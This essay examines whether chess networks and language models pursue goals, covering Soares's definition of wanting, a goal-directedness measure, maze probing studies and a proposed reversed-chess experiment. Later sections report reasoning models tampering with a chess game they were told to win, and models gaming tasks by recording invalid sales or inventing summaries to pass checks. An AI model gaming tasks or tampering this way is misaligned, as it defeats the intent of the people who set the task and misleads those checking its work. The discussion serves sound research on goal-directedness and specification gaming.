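In 2023 Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed counting a system as wanting an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk as if it did. Soares makes no claim about what happens inside such a system, and he adds that it need not want what it was trained for. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree. A program that can checkmate you however you move already wants to win to some degree, because each of your moves is an obstacle.

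One reader objected that a chess program does nothing if you flip the board over, swap some pieces or refuse to make its moves for it. The reader argued that either the program still wants to win, and wanting tells us little about how AI systems behave in the world, or it doesn't, and a system can plan well without wanting anything. Another reader replied that the program wants to win within the space it operates in. It only receives and produces moves, and nothing in its training rewards it for learning that there is a table with a board on it.

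A goal limited to the chessboard still seems to be a goal, although it gives much less cause for concern than one that extends further. If someone swaps two pieces and gives Stockfish the new position, it will look for a win from there. A transcript-only model can't do this, because a game record has no way to express the swap.

Another critic argued that a system good at finding actions that lead to X may be just as good at finding actions that lead to Y when the request changes. It would then have a general skill at working out consequences, and whoever writes the prompt would decide what it pursues. The DeepMind networks that predict move values are like this, since a program could use the same values to pick losing moves. Changing what counts as winning, as well as putting obstacles in a network's way, therefore helps show whether it has a goal of its own.

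### A foolish opening as an obstacle

One obstacle to winning is an opening of random moves, which makes the players seem weak. Chess-GPT plays worse after such an opening, though Karvonen's edits showed that it could win more of these games. This counts against a stable goal of winning, because a model with that goal would play at full strength regardless of how good the players seemed.

This evidence doesn't rule out a more limited goal of winning. The network might still look for winning moves but add the mistakes it expects of a weak player, or it might try to win only when the game looks serious. Some of the weaker play may also come from errors about where the pieces are.

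A change in playing strength alone does not show whether the network has a goal. We also need to know which moves it prefers among those it can find, and whether that preference changes when a different move wins.

### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among n options, the measure is

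G = max over β of the average of [ log p(choice) − log(1/n) ],

where p(choice) is proportional to exp(β × the expected benefit of that choice). Here β again stands for skill, so the measure doesn't require perfect play. The researchers use this form because it is the most random way to reach a given level of success, and so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself.

One example is a mouse that can tell whether cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting value of β predicts exactly this behaviour, with an average log probability of −0.50. Random choice between two directions gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for two options.

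We can apply the same formula to Anna's position, which has 43 legal moves, one of which is mate. We assume that the other 42 are equally good and that players choose them equally often.

| Who chooses the move | Probability of the mate | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| A program that moves at random | 2.3% | 0 |
| Beginners | 60% | 1.59 |
| A network that perfectly predicts beginners | 60% | 1.59 |
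| Experts | 98% | 3.59 |
| A network that perfectly predicts experts | 98% | 3.59 |
| A program that always plays the mate | 100% | 3.76 |

A perfect imitator gets the same score as the people it imitates, because the score depends only on how often each move occurs. We therefore can't use a high score in ordinary games to determine whether a network seeks wins or predicts people who do.

A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 percent of the time would also score 0.19, so one has to check separately whether a system pursues or avoids an outcome. The score also falls when the goal is easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small grid world, optimal policies scored lower because more policies would have reached it by accident. For the same reason, beating an opponent that moves at random is weak evidence of a goal.

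The test result also depends on which outcome we measure. Any program that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model against the text it writes. For a chess network, it is better to measure the result of the game.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a choice affects an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system looks at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. Apart from rules about repetition, a chess move affects the result only through the position it creates. Evidence that a network aims to win is therefore at least as good evidence that it aims for positions of some kind. These might be winning positions, or positions that tend to occur in strong players'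 games. The two kinds overlap heavily in ordinary chess, but they suggest that changing the situation could separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit the behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, because it depends on how the researcher describes the agent and the goal. Winning a tennis match is a different goal from winning it by a certain margin, but the same play may fit both. They also point out that these models usually treat a single agent in an environment that has no aims. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best choice for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become too large.

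Chess has two players, but a researcher can avoid most of the second difficulty by using an engine with fixed settings as the opponent and treating it as part of the environment. The first difficulty remains, but a researcher can still compare two hypotheses, for example that the network predicts the players' moves and that it tries to win, by looking for positions where they imply different moves.

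### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. On the smallest mazes, 97 percent of its steps lay on a shortest path, and on the largest, 79 percent did. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on particular layouts.

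In mazes where the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong steps went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A habit from training can therefore affect a model's choices even while it pursues a stated goal. A chess network's preference for queen moves to f7 could be a habit of this kind.

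The researchers then used a probe to decode a rough map of the maze from the model's activations. It identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, on average. Of the steps that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58 percent would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests the model often pursued the goal with a wrong idea of where things were. Dennett makes a similar point with an optical illusion. A man trained to press the button under the longer of two lines will press the one under the line that looks longer.

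However, the model could only step in four directions, so some of its wrong steps would fit even an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, its steps fitted the real maze better than the decoded one.

Another probe was used to predict the model's plan from its activations. It predicted the next step correctly 42 percent of the time from activations before the model began to reason, and 66 percent of the time from activations afterwards. From the earlier activations, it predicted all of the first five steps correctly in 7 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

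The study's main weakness is that it doesn't establish that the model used these representations. The researchers tried to change the model's steps through the maze by replacing some of its activations with ones from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place. This worked only when they changed every layer at once, either at the text of the map or just before the model's answer. They studied only one model, and its prompt stated the goal, so the results don't show whether prediction alone can produce a goal. But the method would suit chess, where researchers could judge a network's moves against the board it represents, which may differ from the real one.

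### Models told to beat an engine

In 2025, Palisade Research told reasoning models to beat a strong chess engine, and some of them tampered with the game. By Soares's criterion, this looks like a stronger kind of wanting than good play, because the models did more than play moves to get the result. It also shows that a system can pursue a goal by acting outside the game if it has the means to do so.

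But the models were told to win, and any model that follows instructions will try to, whether or not it would otherwise have cared about winning. The tampering shows that some models pursued the win by means that the person who asked for it presumably didn't intend.

Reinforcement learning may also have contributed. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied how often models score well on a task by doing something nobody intended. In one of their eight settings, a model can reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, it has to summarise an article from an empty file and can pass a loose automatic check by inventing a summary.

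The researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had trained the first model with reinforcement learning for reasoning to produce the second. The second model exploited the tasks more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in coding tasks and 43 percent in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. The researchers also couldn't tell how much came from rewards for similar tricks during training and how much from the style of reasoning that such training produces. Telling a model not to use a particular trick made nearly all the leading models they tested use it less, but didn't stop them completely.

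A transcript-only model has no instruction to win and has never received a reward for a result. It can only write a game record, so the closest it could come to tampering with a game would be to write that it had won before the game was over. When GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct ended games early in Acher's tests, it recorded a win for its opponent, which fits prediction much better than an attempt to win by tampering.

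### What models write about their moves

Asking a model what it is trying to do is not a reliable test. A model trained only on game transcripts can't answer because it writes only moves, and a general language model's answer may have little to do with how it chose its moves.

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini choose and explain a move in each of 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. Parfenova removed direct mentions of moves from the explanations, then had language models guess the chosen move from the position and the remaining text. If an explanation gives the real reasons for a move, those reasons should help identify the move.

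GPT-4.1-mini identified its own earlier choice about 39 percent of the time, but two other models managed at most 10 percent. On a set of 50 puzzles, one of those two, Llama-3.3-70B, named the chosen move 5 percent of the time from the position alone, 7 percent with the edited explanation and 68 percent with the original one. So the original explanations helped mainly because they named the move.

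The explanations were also a poor guide to whether the move was right. In pawn endings, when the explanation mentioned a fitting idea, such as a passed pawn, the success rate for recovering GPT-4.1-mini's move rose from 26 to 55 percent, but the share of correct moves rose only from 11 to 14 percent. Explanations could still influence a choice. In two of three prompt styles, adding an explanation from a different puzzle made another language model 16 to 18 percentage points less likely to rank the correct move among its top three.

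The models that guessed the moves were weak at chess, so they may have missed useful hints, and Parfenova did not compare the results with people's explanations of the same positions. The study also looked at reasons for individual moves rather than statements about goals, which are even harder to check because "I am trying to win" fits almost any move. A model trained on chess books could write that whether or not winning played any part in its choice.

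### An experiment to separate prediction from winning

Dennett describes a mouse that has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food. If someone moves the bar an inch further, a mouse that has learned only the movements will poke at the air, while a mouse that wants the food will take a fifth step. A similar test for chess would change which move wins while leaving the familiar cues in place.

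The test needs positions where most people find a mate in one, and positions where most people overlook it and play a natural move that loses. The researchers would reach each position through two sequences of moves, one that suggests weak players and one that suggests strong players. They would use both ordinary chess and a reversed version in which whoever gives checkmate loses, so the mate that people usually play becomes a losing move.

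The network would have to learn the reversed game from records with a header that names the game. The researchers could create these records by having engines of different strengths play by the reversed rule. They would leave every position that allows a certain type of mate, such as mate by a knight, out of the records and use those positions for the test. An imitator that relies on familiar patterns would have been trained on this type of mate only in ordinary chess, where people play it.

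The table gives invented figures for the probability of playing the mate. The win-seeker tries to win for whichever side is to move.

| Position and game | Imitator, weak players | Imitator, strong players | Win-seeker, any players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mate, ordinary chess | 60% | 98% | near 100% |
| Overlooked mate, ordinary chess | 10% | 70% | near 100% |
| Familiar mate, reversed chess | 60% | 98% | near 0% |
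| Overlooked mate, reversed chess | 10% | 70% | near 0% |

A better predictor might infer that players in the reversed game want to avoid giving checkmate, and it would then avoid the mates too. Responding to the reversed rule would therefore be evidence of a model of winning, but not of a goal. Cues about the players' skill would distinguish this predictor from the win-seeker. It would still predict that weak players miss mates in ordinary chess and give checkmate by mistake in the reversed game, while the win-seeker would choose good moves in both games regardless of how skilled the players seemed.

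Researchers should measure the model's move probabilities directly. At a temperature near zero, an imitator that gives a familiar checkmate a 60 percent probability would play it every time, just as a model seeking a win would. Recording a win in the game's header would not distinguish them either, because it only makes the model predict the moves of players who won.

The researchers would also have to rule out ignorance as the reason a network misses a mate. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues in which researchers first estimate what a system can do, then compare its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities. The researchers could write the mating move into the record and check whether the network adds "#", the symbol for checkmate. They could also use a probe to check that it has the pieces in the right places. If a network passed both checks but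 missed the mate only when the players seemed weak, losing track of the board or failing to recognise checkmate would not explain the miss.

If the network found the mates in ordinary chess whatever the cues, but also played them in the reversed game, it might have a goal of giving checkmate, or just a strong habit of doing so. It would be strong evidence of a goal of winning if the network's choices changed with the rule but not with the players' apparent strength, and this held for several types of mate missing from the reversed records.
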